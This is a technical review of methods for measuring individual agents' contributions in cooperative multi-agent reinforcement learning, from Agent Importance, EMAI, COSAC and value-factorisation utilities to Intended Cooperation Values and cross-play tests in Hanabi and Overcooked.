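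According to earlier research that Mahjoub and colleagues cite, the best plan in MMM2 requires some marines to die early. They see this pattern in MAPPO's scores, where a group of marines has low importance. A dead marine can only take the no-op action, so replacing its action changes nothing, and its score is zero for the rest of the battle. Zero is correct for each of those steps, but if the team wins because those marines drew the enemy's fire, a low score understates their contribution.

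An agent's importance always depends on the score used to measure it, and the training reward may not be the score an evaluator cares about. *Agents that Matter* (2026) examines a team of language models that gives medical advice, replacing the model behind one agent at a time. The ranking of agents by diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by ethical reasoning.

### The agent that opened the door

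A one-step measure can miss an essential agent. For example, only agent 1 can open a certain door, and it does so at step 1. Agent 2 walks through the door and reaches a goal at step 5, which earns the team a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

To score agent 1 at step 1, we replace its action with a no-op in a copy of the simulator. The door stays closed in the copy, but the reward at step 1 is 0 either way, so the difference is 0. We then discard the copy and continue in the original, where the door is open. Nothing agent 1 does in steps 2 to 5 affects the reward, so its Agent Importance is 0. Agent 2 makes a difference of 1 at step 5 and none before, so its average over the five steps is 0.2.

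| Measure | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Importance | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value for each step, averaged | 0 | 0.2 |
| Individual reward for reaching the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Return lost if the agent does nothing all episode | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value for the whole episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three measures identify the same agents as important, and all three wrongly leave out agent 1. Individual rewards can't reveal this error because the environment gives them on success to the agent that completes the task. In a warehouse, the reward goes to the robot that makes the delivery, not to the one that cleared the aisle a hundred steps earlier.

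The high correlation with Shapley values has the same weakness. With 20 agents, Mahjoub and colleagues' exact calculation took 8,065 seconds for 1,048,576 coalitions, or 7.7 milliseconds per coalition, about the time one ordinary step takes. Each coalition therefore seems to have played a single step rather than an episode. Their tests support Agent Importance as a fast substitute for one-step Shapley values but don't test whether one step is long enough.

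Agent Importance reflects an agent's own preparation, such as walking to a food item, if the agent later helps load it. It misses help that leads to reward only through a teammate's later action. Such help is probably uncommon in foraging and more common in football, where a good pass may lead to a goal many steps later. A log would record agent 1 opening the door if the evaluator had chosen to count door openings, as with the process diagnostics of Cardei and colleagues.

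One remedy is to keep the agent inactive for the whole episode. This takes one extra episode per agent, so if episodes are equally long, it needs as many simulator steps as Agent Importance, but without copying at every step. But the episodes with and without the agent become more different as they go on, so chance affects the comparison more and we need to average over more episodes. The teammates also spend longer in situations they never encountered in training.

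A compromise is to replace a single action and then let all the agents continue normally until the end. In the example, agent 1 might then open the door at step 2, and the team would lose only time. This shows whether that action mattered, which is different from whether the agent matters. It also requires much more computation. For four robots and a 500-step episode, it takes 501,000 extra simulator steps, compared with 2,000 for either of the other methods.

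This limitation was known long before Agent Importance. In 2002, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert extended the difference reward to whole sequences of actions in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer distinguish the question of which agent deserves credit from the question of which earlier action does. Agent Importance addresses only the first. Agogino and Tumer also connect the two questions by treating each decision on a single agent's path as a separate agent. If doing nothing ends the path, the difference reward for a decision is all the reward earned from then on. By that rule, opening the door would earn the full reward.

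Tumer and Agogino warned in 2004 that rewards which produce good collaboration in one step may produce poor collaboration later. Training methods have since tried to assign credit across both agents and time steps. *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes an early one. In *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) divide the team's reward over both. They note that the guarantees of some recent methods hold only if a learned model predicts the reward accurately, which makes those methods unreliable in practice.

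### EMAI: learning when an agent can act at random

EMAI, a method by Chen and colleagues, takes later rewards into account. It trains a masking agent for each member of an already trained team. Each masking agent sees only what its member sees and decides when to replace that member's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's return close to its original value, which Chen and colleagues estimate from 500 episodes. The less likely a masking agent is to replace its member's action at a given step, the more important that member is at that step.

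In the door example, a random action by agent 1 at step 1 would often leave the door closed, and the team would miss its reward four steps later. A well-trained masking agent should therefore leave agent 1 alone at step 1 and randomise its actions afterwards. We would then know when agent 1 matters, which we can't learn by removing it for a whole episode.

EMAI treats the team as a black box, so it needs the members' observations and actions but not their networks or value estimates. It also needs a simulator, the team's reward and a second round of multi-agent training, which can fail. Its scores are probabilities of replacement, so they don't measure how much reward an agent contributes.

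Chen and colleagues tested how faithful EMAI's explanations were by randomising the actions of the agent it rated most important at each step, and comparing the change in return with the change from randomising an agent chosen by chance. In a battle with 27 agents, the three rival methods were little better than chance, or worse. But the test uses the same operation that EMAI learns from, which gives EMAI an advantage. It also ignores the direction of the change, so an agent whose random actions improve the return would count as important.

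Two practical tests are more independent of the training objective. In the first, Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the agent rated most important. In a battle with eight marines, this lowered the return by 1.43 when EMAI chose the agent and by 0.53 when the best rival method did. In the second, they replaced the current action with one that an important agent had taken in a similar situation in a high-scoring episode. This raised the return by 1.44 in a football counter-attack, compared with 0.07 for the best rival method. In a smaller football task the gain was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the benefit there is much less certain.

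### COSAC: fitting a model to recorded runs

Another approach is to estimate contributions from runs that the team has already played. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, developed one for training teams whose members act one after another, such as language models that plan, write and review a program. They assume that each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and sees what earlier agents did. The simplest version also assumes that the team's reward is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

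$$\hat f(a_1,\dots,a_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi_k(a_k)$$

Each possible action of each agent gets a score, φₖ(aₖ). Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large values, fits these scores so that their sum predicts the recorded rewards. To find an agent's credit, the algorithm keeps the earlier agents' actions fixed and reruns the later agents' policies, both for the action the agent took and for alternatives drawn from its own policy. The credit is the difference in predicted reward between the two cases. The algorithm doesn't need to collect new runs or rewards.

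We can fit the door example into this form by giving each agent one decision. Suppose agent 1 opens the door half the time, and agent 2 goes through exactly when it is open. Opening and going through always occur together, so we can't tell from the records how much each is worth, and the regression gives half a point to each. Opening the door still gets the correct credit of 0.5, which is the reward of 1 after opening minus the average reward of 0.5. Half of this credit comes from agent 1's own points and half from its effect on agent 2.

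If agent 1 learns to open the door every time, its credit drops to 0 even though the team still depends on it. Retention has the same weakness.

An additive model fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. Deshmukh and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents that each choose one of four numbered actions. The team earns 1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and −1 otherwise. If the agents choose evenly among their actions, each action earns 0 on average, so the best additive model predicts 0 for every pair of actions, even though the agents' choices completely determine the reward.

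Adding a term for every pair of actions raised the share of variation in new rewards that the model explained from 18% to 64%, and cut the average squared error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. In training, the version with pairs did best, with a regret of 0.084. The additive version (0.144) did worse than giving both agents the shared reward (0.104). But the version with pairs needs many more terms in larger teams. Ten agents with four actions each have 40 separate actions and 720 pairs of actions, and some tasks also depend on combinations of three or more actions.

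Deshmukh and colleagues prove a limit on the error in an agent's credit. The limit depends on how badly the model fits the reward and how strongly the agent's action changes what later agents do, and it is zero if the model is exact. In simulated teams where they could calculate the correct credits, COSAC was the most accurate of four methods. With 16 agents, its squared error was about one-thirtieth of the error from using the shared reward, and half the error of a method that replays the later agents and scores every replay.

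The results with language models are less clear. On ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced the average shortfall in reward during training by 61% compared with using the shared reward, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better on four tasks, equally well on two and worse on four. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final reward.

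These experiments measure how well COSAC trains a team. Using it to evaluate a finished team of robots would take further work, because robots act at the same time and hundreds of times per episode. Deshmukh and colleagues leave tasks with many steps as an open problem. Finished teams also tend to repeat the same actions. If agent 1 opened the door in every recorded run, the records don't show what happens when it doesn't, and an evaluator would have to make it act differently to find out.

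## Reading contributions from the agents' own policies and value estimates

Removing an agent, even for one step, takes a simulator and extra computation. The trained networks already contain numbers about every agent, so an evaluator might hope to read contributions directly from them. VDN and QMIX are obvious candidates because they compute a separate value for each agent, but it is misleading, though common, to treat those values as marginal contributions. *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes such methods as learning each agent's marginal contribution.

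### Why the values in VDN and QMIX are not contributions

VDN writes the team's Q-value as a sum of one value per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\sum_{i}Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training fits only this total, so it doesn't determine how the value is split between the agents. The split can also change without affecting behaviour, because an agent's best action stays the same if the values of all its actions shift by the same amount. Sunehag and colleagues did not require the individual values to be Q-values for any particular reward.

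Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. They assume that the agents chose their actions independently in the training data and sometimes tried every action. In the simplest case, where every agent sees the full state s, one round of fitting gives

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a_i]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s]+w_i(s),\qquad \sum_i w_i(s)=0$$

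Here y is the training target, the reward plus the estimated future return. The first term is the average of y when agent i takes action aᵢ, and the second depends on the average of y over all agents' actions. The last term, wᵢ(s), can take any values that sum to zero across the team.

Suppose robot 1 earns the team 10 points if it delivers and 0 if it waits, and nothing robot 2 does makes any difference. In the training data, each robot takes each of its two actions half the time. The average of y is then 5, and these are two of the infinitely many solutions:

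| Solution | Robot 1 delivers | Robot 1 waits | Robot 2, either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| w₁ = −7.5, w₂ = 7.5 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The total is correctly 10 or 0 in both rows. But in the second row, the useless robot has a value of 10 and the robot that makes the delivery has a value of 0. Even in the first row, the useless robot gets 2.5. Because wᵢ can also change from state to state, an agent's value can rise during an episode without the agent becoming more useful.

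The gap between two actions of the same agent is more informative. Delivering is worth 10 more than waiting in both rows, and robot 2's gap is 0 in both. Wang and colleagues compare this gap to a difference reward that replaces the agent's action with its usual behaviour in the data. But the gap has the weaknesses of any single removal. In the storeroom team, if B nearly always carries parcels in the training data, A's gap between carrying and waiting is close to zero.

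*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that VDN's team advantage, the gap in value between a joint action and the best one, is the sum of the agents' individual advantages. The arbitrary terms in the agents' values cancel out of these advantages. But a trained VDN agent always takes its highest-valued action, so its advantage is always zero, and ranking the agents by advantage would leave them all tied. An evaluator would have to compare the value of the chosen action with that of a no-op instead.

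Individual values can still look sensible. Sunehag and colleagues plotted them for one game of Fetch, and each agent's value generally rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries. It probably helped that the two agents shared a network, which can't easily add a constant for one agent and subtract it for the other. Each reward in Fetch comes from a single agent's action, so we can't tell from this example what the values would look like when two agents have to act together.

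Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the individual values in VDN are strictly "utilities", since none of them alone estimates an expected return. QMIX constrains these values even less, because its mixing network can approximate any function that never falls when one of them rises. If we multiply agent 1's values by 100, the mixing network can divide them by 100 again. The size of the gap between two actions' values is therefore meaningless, and only the order of an agent's actions is meaningful. *QLLM* (2025) also criticises mixing networks as hard to interpret.

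An evaluator can avoid the arbitrary split by using the team's total value. The evaluator replaces one agent's action with a no-op, passes all the individual values through the mixing network again, and measures how far the total falls. This is a learned version of the difference reward, so its accuracy depends on the network's estimate. QMIX can't correctly represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment, which are the tasks where coordination matters most. Other uses don't require the numbers to measure contribution. For example, an evaluator can search for likely failures using a critic's gradients or disagreement between agents' Q-values.

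### Intended Cooperation Values

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at an agent's effect on its teammates' policies. Its Intended Cooperation Value (ICV) can be computed without any reward or value estimate, so it would suit an operator who has the trained policies and some recordings but no score for how well the team did.

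The idea starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. A standard example is keeping many options open, which earlier work trained agents to do. Selmonaj and colleagues argue that in a team it can be more useful for an agent to be certain of what to do. In their example, two players must reach a target, and player 1 steps on a key that unlocks a shortcut for player 2. Player 2 now has one more possible move, but its policy puts most of its probability on the shortcut. Unlocking a door that led nowhere would also have given player 2 another move, but not a useful one.

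Agents in most MARL environments act at the same time, so it is hard to tell whose action changed a teammate's situation. ICV replays each step as if the agents had moved one after another:

1. Take the recorded states before and after the step.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Starting from the earlier state, move the first agent to where it ended up and leave everyone else where they were.
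4. Compare the policies of the agents later in the order before and after this change. The difference is the first agent's score for the step.
5. Do the same for the second agent, and so on. The last agent gets no score in this order, because no teammate is left for it to affect.

If agent i is k-th in the order and Cᵢ is the set of agents after it, its ICV over T steps is

$$\Phi_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\nu(C_i,s_{t,(k)})-\nu(C_i,s_{t,(k-1)})\Big]$$

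where sₜ,₍ₖ₎ is the state after k agents have moved and ν is one of the scores below. The exact definition averages over all orders in which agent i isn't last, while this version uses one random order per step. Some simulators process actions one by one anyway, and ICV can then use their intermediate states directly.

The teammates had already chosen their real actions before the step began, so they never reacted to these intermediate states. ICV measures how they would act in those states, which is why its name includes the word "intended". Player 1 therefore gets credit for opening the shortcut even if player 2 heads the other way at the same moment.

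The replay assumes that the state divides into one part per agent and that each action changes only that agent's part. A door or a football belongs to no agent, so someone has to decide whose move changes it. The rebuilt states can also be impossible. If A enters a cell that B leaves in the same step, moving A first puts both in one cell, a state the networks were never trained on.

ICV also differs from an ordinary Shapley value because it leaves out the orders in which an agent is last. Suppose two agents step next to a food item at the same time, and a central critic's estimate rises from 4 to 10 only when both are there. The Shapley value would give each agent 3, but ICV would give each 0 because it counts only the order in which that agent moves first, and the first move alone doesn't change the estimate.

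### Scores for value, certainty and agreement

Selmonaj and colleagues define three main versions of ν. The first adds up the value estimates of the agents that have yet to move:

$$\nu_{value}=\sum_{j\in C_i}V^j(s)$$

If the team has one central critic, this is V(s). This version does need a value estimate, and the researchers use it mainly to check the other two.

The second measures how certain the later agents are about what to do. It adds up how far the entropy H of each agent's policy falls below its maximum, log |Aʲ|, where |Aʲ| is the number of actions agent j has:

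$$\nu_{certainty}=\sum_{j\in C_i}\Big(\log|A^j|-H\big(\pi^j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big)$$

The third measures whether agents would act alike in the same position. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two probability distributions p and q with their average m:

$$JSD(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The agreement score is

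$$\nu_{agreement}=\sum_{j\in C_i}\Big[2-JSD\big(\pi^i(o_j),\pi^j(o_j)\big)-JSD\big(\pi^i(o_i),\pi^j(o_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first divergence compares the two policies on agent j's observation, and the second compares them on agent i's. This comparison is fair, but it is useless for a team whose agents share one network without identifiers, because their policies are identical and the score is always at its maximum.

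A worked example shows how the certainty score behaves. Player 2 can move in four directions, and we consider three things that player 1's action might do to its policy:

| Player 2's move | Before | Shortcut opens on the left | Player 2 heads for a dead end below | All four routes become equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Down | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Left | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
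| Right | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| Certainty (2 − entropy) | 0.31 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Player 1's score | | +0.84 | +0.84 | −0.31 |

Player 1 gets the same score, 0.84, for opening the shortcut and for misleading player 2 into a dead end, because entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which action they favour. In the last column, player 1 gets a negative score for clearing every route.

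### Where certainty and value agreed

Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether certainty and agreement could be used as proxies for value in three games. The first was a version of Level-Based Foraging in which all agents have to surround the same apple and load it together. In one example, after agent 1 moved to the cell below an apple, all the agents became more certain of their actions and their value estimates rose. The researchers suggest that the move showed the others where to go. Over 500 episodes, the agents on average raised their teammates' certainty and value estimates. Agent 2 had the same role as agents 0 and 1 but followed a different strategy, and the agreement score separated it from the rest.

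The second game was tag, in which predators chase prey in the particle environment, again over 500 episodes. Certainty and value agreed when a prey affected other prey, but not when a predator affected prey. In that case, the prey became more certain, probably because they fled, while their value fell. The researchers concluded that predators benefited from being less certain and keeping their options open during a chase. They acknowledge that higher certainty can indicate either a good or a bad effect.

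The third was Google Research Football with TiZero, a strong existing model whose players share one network and differ only by player number. The researchers replayed the moves in a fixed order, first the opponents as a group, then the teammates as a group, and then the player with the ball. In one match, the contribution scores changed noticeably around three events. Just before one of these, a goal by TiZero's team, the opponents made the striker less certain and lowered its value estimate, while its teammates made it more certain. Over 50 matches, the effects on three attacking players' certainty again roughly followed the effects on value. The player with the ball had almost no effect on either, on average.

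| Game | Effect measured | Certainty and value |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Agents on teammates | Both rose |
| Tag | Prey on other prey | Agreed |
| Tag | Predators on prey | Certainty rose, value fell |
| Football | Both groups on three attackers | Roughly agreed |
| Football | Both groups on the player with the ball | Both near zero |

Selmonaj and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the player with the ball copes well with disturbance, because its choice of actions kept changing a great deal. Helpful and harmful effects could also have cancelled out, and they give such cancellation as a reason for rescaling their scores. Before rescaling, the largest average score was only about 0.06 in foraging, 0.08 in tag and 0.04 in football.

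The football experiment also doesn't test individual contribution, because it gives one score to all the teammates together and so can't show which of them helped the striker. The order never changes either, so the experiment doesn't average over orders as the Shapley value does.

### How far to trust the scores

The evidence that certainty tracks value is mostly visual. Selmonaj and colleagues show curves and bars and call the match "reasonable", but they don't report a correlation or how often the two scores have opposite signs. An evaluator who has only the policies would need this information, because the certainty score alone doesn't distinguish a helpful teammate from an approaching predator. The researchers recommend using knowledge of the task to interpret the scores. In foraging, for instance, being certain about loading is usually good. This is sensible, but it brings back some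 of the judgement about success that the method was meant to avoid.

Value is also an imperfect standard. Selmonaj and colleagues justify using it by citing *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), which studied how single pieces of information affect one agent's value estimate. But Beechey and colleagues found that such scores explain the estimate as a prediction, not the agent's performance. In one of their examples, moving north is always best, so learning its own position can't help the agent. Its vertical coordinate still gets a score of −0.5 in one cell, because the expected return is lower there than in the average cell. This result doesn't refute ICV, which moves agents instead of hiding information, but the citation doesn't establish that ICV measures contribution either.

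The value score can penalise an agent for finishing a job. A critic estimates future reward, so if three parcels remain and a robot delivers one, the estimate might fall from 3 to 2. The usual advantage formula adds the 1 point the team just earned, but ICV treats the reward within a step as zero, so the delivering robot would score −1 unless it was last in the order. Sunehag and colleagues saw a similar fall in Fetch, where the team's estimated value dropped shortly after each reward.

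A more convincing test would compare ICV with how the team performs when an agent does nothing for a whole episode. If the agents with the highest certainty scores were also the ones whose inactivity hurt the team's performance most, ICV would be a way to find them with little computation. The researchers didn't run this comparison.

The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state. With limited vision, a robot may clear an aisle that its teammate can't see yet. The teammate's policy doesn't change, so the helpful robot gets no credit. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be less accurate when agents have limited vision, as they do in most of the standard environments. ICV also needs policies that assign probabilities to actions. An agent trained with VDN or QMIX takes its highest-valued action, so its certainty is always at the maximum and teammates can't change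 it.

ICV has an advantage over Agent Importance when teammates can see what happens. Agent Importance gave agent 1 no credit for opening the door that led to agent 2's reward. If agent 2 sees the door open and becomes more certain of going through it, ICV credits agent 1 immediately, provided the replay counts the door opening as part of agent 1's move.

### A gap in the proof about information

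To justify the certainty score theoretically, Selmonaj and colleagues equate the change in a teammate's certainty with the mutual information between agent i's action and the teammate's action (their Proposition 2). Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another on average, and it can't be negative. The two can't be equal in general, because the certainty score is sometimes negative, as with the −0.31 in the table.

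The proof subtracts the teammate's entropy after one particular action by agent i from its entropy before, and calls the result mutual information. But mutual information is the average of this difference over all the actions that agent i might have taken. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* averages the same difference over all outcomes to obtain mutual information in neuroscience. The difference for a single outcome can be negative. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes a similar case, in which weak evidence of an unusual stimulus at first increases uncertainty. The information for that stimulus is then negative, although the average over all stimuli is not.

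Averaging over agent i's actions would not be enough to repair the proof. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to do nothing, which leaves player 2's policy unchanged, or to clear all the routes, which makes player 2's four moves equally likely. The certainty score is 0 in the first case and −0.31 in the second, so it averages −0.16, while the mutual information is +0.08.

Mutual information and ICV differ because they start from different policies. Mutual information starts from the average of the policies player 2 might end up with, which has an entropy of 1.92 bits here, while ICV starts from player 2's policy before player 1 moved, which has an entropy of 1.69 bits. The proof requires these policies to be the same, but training doesn't guarantee this.

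The proposition also links the score to "empowerment", the most influence an agent could have over its teammates' actions. That link depends on the same equation, so it fails too. The experiments are unaffected because they use the certainty score as defined. Some of their scores are negative. In football, for example, the opponents made the right-sided attacker less certain. An evaluator can still report the score as a change in certainty but should not describe it as information or empowerment.

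*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a different formula, which does have the property that the proposition needs. It rewards an agent during training for changing what its teammates do, and measures the change with the KL divergence, which is never negative and whose average is the mutual information. But the KL divergence doesn't show whether the teammates became more or less certain, and it has the same difficulty with harmful influence.

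### Influence that helps and influence that harms

Training results give some idea of how much it matters whether an agent's influence is helpful or harmful. *MAGIC* uses a learned model of the environment to predict how teammates' positions and other features would differ over the next few steps if one agent had acted differently. It rewards the agent for this influence, but reduces the reward when the team's prospects get worse. On a predator–prey task, the full method earned a return of 57.6. Without the reduction for harmful steps, the return was 47.3, and with influence measured over only one step, it was 41.8.

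These figures come from teams that learned from influence, so they don't directly test influence as a way of evaluating agents. They suggest that influence alone is a poor guide to what helps a team, and that much of the useful influence takes more than one step to appear. ICV looks only one step ahead. When teams used a learned model to look further, their average win rate on three StarCraft maps rose from 82.5% with one step to 88.8% with three, then fell to 68.2% with ten as prediction errors built up. An evaluator with an accurate simulator could avoid those errors.

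*MAGIC* evaluates each step for the team as a whole, so an agent can still earn a reward for harmful influence if its teammates did well at the same moment. *CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperative driving, instead combines an agent's influence on a teammate's next action with an estimate of how much better that action was for the team than the teammate's usual behaviour. Evaluators could add the same combination to ICV when they have a reliable critic, but not when they have only the policies.

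For now, ICV is probably most useful for deciding which parts of a long recording to watch. A football match in these experiments lasts 3,000 steps, and the researchers found a lost ball and two goals by looking at sudden changes in the ICV scores. A person could then review what each player did at those moments. The scores also depend on who the teammates are. When player 1 steps on the key, player 2 becomes more certain because it learned in training what usually happens next, but a partner from another team might not react at all.

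## Pairing an agent with new partners

A robot that works well with its usual teammates may be good at the job, or it may only fit their habits. An evaluator can't tell which from its record with those teammates alone, but can find out by leaving the robot's policy unchanged and giving it a new partner. The reverse test keeps the teammates and replaces the robot's action with a stand-in.

### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

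In self-play, agents play with the partners they trained with. In cross-play, members of separately trained teams play together. The teams usually come from the same algorithm and differ only in their random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definitions for two agents. A team's self-play score is its expected return J. If team A consists of agents A₁ and A₂, and team B of B₁ and B₂, their cross-play score is

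$$XP(A,B)=\tfrac12\big[J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)\big]$$

With several teams, the gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score.

Suppose two robots meet head-on in an aisle, and each swerves to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and earn 1. Otherwise they collide and earn 0. Either convention earns full reward, so training has no reason to prefer one. In this invented example, three training runs settle on left and one on right:

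| | Left 1 | Left 2 | Left 3 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 1 and the other 12 cells average 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. With new partners, each left-swerving agent averages 2/3, while the right-swerving agent averages 0 even though it is equally competent. An agent that picks a side at random scores 0.5 with every partner, including its own, so its gap is zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the self-play score is high.

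Cross-play can also expose idle agents. Suppose A₁ delivers all 10 of team A's parcels and B₂ delivers all 10 of team B's. Pairing A₁ with B₂ combines two working robots, while B₁ and A₂ may deliver nothing together. The formula averages these two results, so an evaluator of individual agents should look at them separately.

### Other-Play and the card game Hanabi

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people. They reasoned that if agents from two runs of the same method can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with people. "Zero-shot" means that the partners get no practice together.

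"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination uses a game with ten levers to show why agents that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with new ones. Two players each pull a lever, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A team that trains together settles on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only a ninth of the time, for an expected reward of 0.11. Strangers would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

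Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. In every training episode, each agent gets its own random relabelling φ of whatever could be swapped without changing the game, so the agents can't agree on "lever 3". For two agents, training looks for

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[J(\pi_1,\varphi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Other-Play doesn't help the robots in the aisle, where the only two options are interchangeable. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that Other-Play can leave agents with no signal to coordinate on, and adds one by letting agents read each other's attention during the game.

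Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. The card colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers started from SAD, the best learning method for Hanabi at the time, and also tried adding an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained 12 networks with each method, using four network designs and three seeds for each, and each pair played 10,000 games.

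| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

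The last column shows that, with the auxiliary task alone, leaving out one network raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09. That network must therefore have averaged only about 0.5 points with the other eleven. It must still have scored about 24 with a copy of itself, because self-play scores varied so little.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the difference is large. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so cross-play with such similar agents was a poor predictor of how well it would play with people.

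### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test environment based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games on each of five kitchen layouts. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. They used one imitator as a training partner for a new agent and kept the other, the "proxy human", for testing.

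Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy human. So did agents from population-based training, in which three agents learn by playing with each other. The agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy to check that the proxy wasn't simply a poor player. This agent showed how much a well-matched partner could achieve, and the self-play agents fell far short of it.

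In the second experiment, 60 people each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator again scored highest overall, though by a smaller margin than in simulation. One obvious failure was that the self-play agent used only the top pot in one kitchen, so it stood waiting for that soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. People also learned to work around the agents, for example by stepping out of the way of one that always took the same route. A decent score with a person may therefore be due more to the person than to the agent.

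Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that training with an imitator helps merely because it exposes the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found evidence for it. They saved situations from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further training, in which each agent still played only with its own partner. These are the average scores of ten agents on the three layouts that had a large gap:

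| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play with added starts | Cross-play with added starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations, rather than clashing conventions, cause most of the failures. This conclusion fits Forced Coordination, where the gap fell by 87%, better than Coordination Ring, where it fell by 40%. They tested only trained agents, so unfamiliar situations may explain fewer of the failures with human partners. Still, a low cross-play score doesn't establish that two agents have incompatible conventions, because one of them may be in a situation it didn't encounter in training.

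### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent cross-play scores in Hanabi come from IPPO, a standard algorithm, with only one setting changed, a larger entropy bonus (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). The bonus rewards varied choices during training, which discourages an agent from settling on an arbitrary signal. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

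| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best for two players was 24.30, so the record is a small improvement. The contrast between the two settings is more important. With four players, the small bonus produced teams that scored nearly 25 together and almost nothing when their members were mixed across teams, so an evaluator who looked only at self-play would have preferred them.

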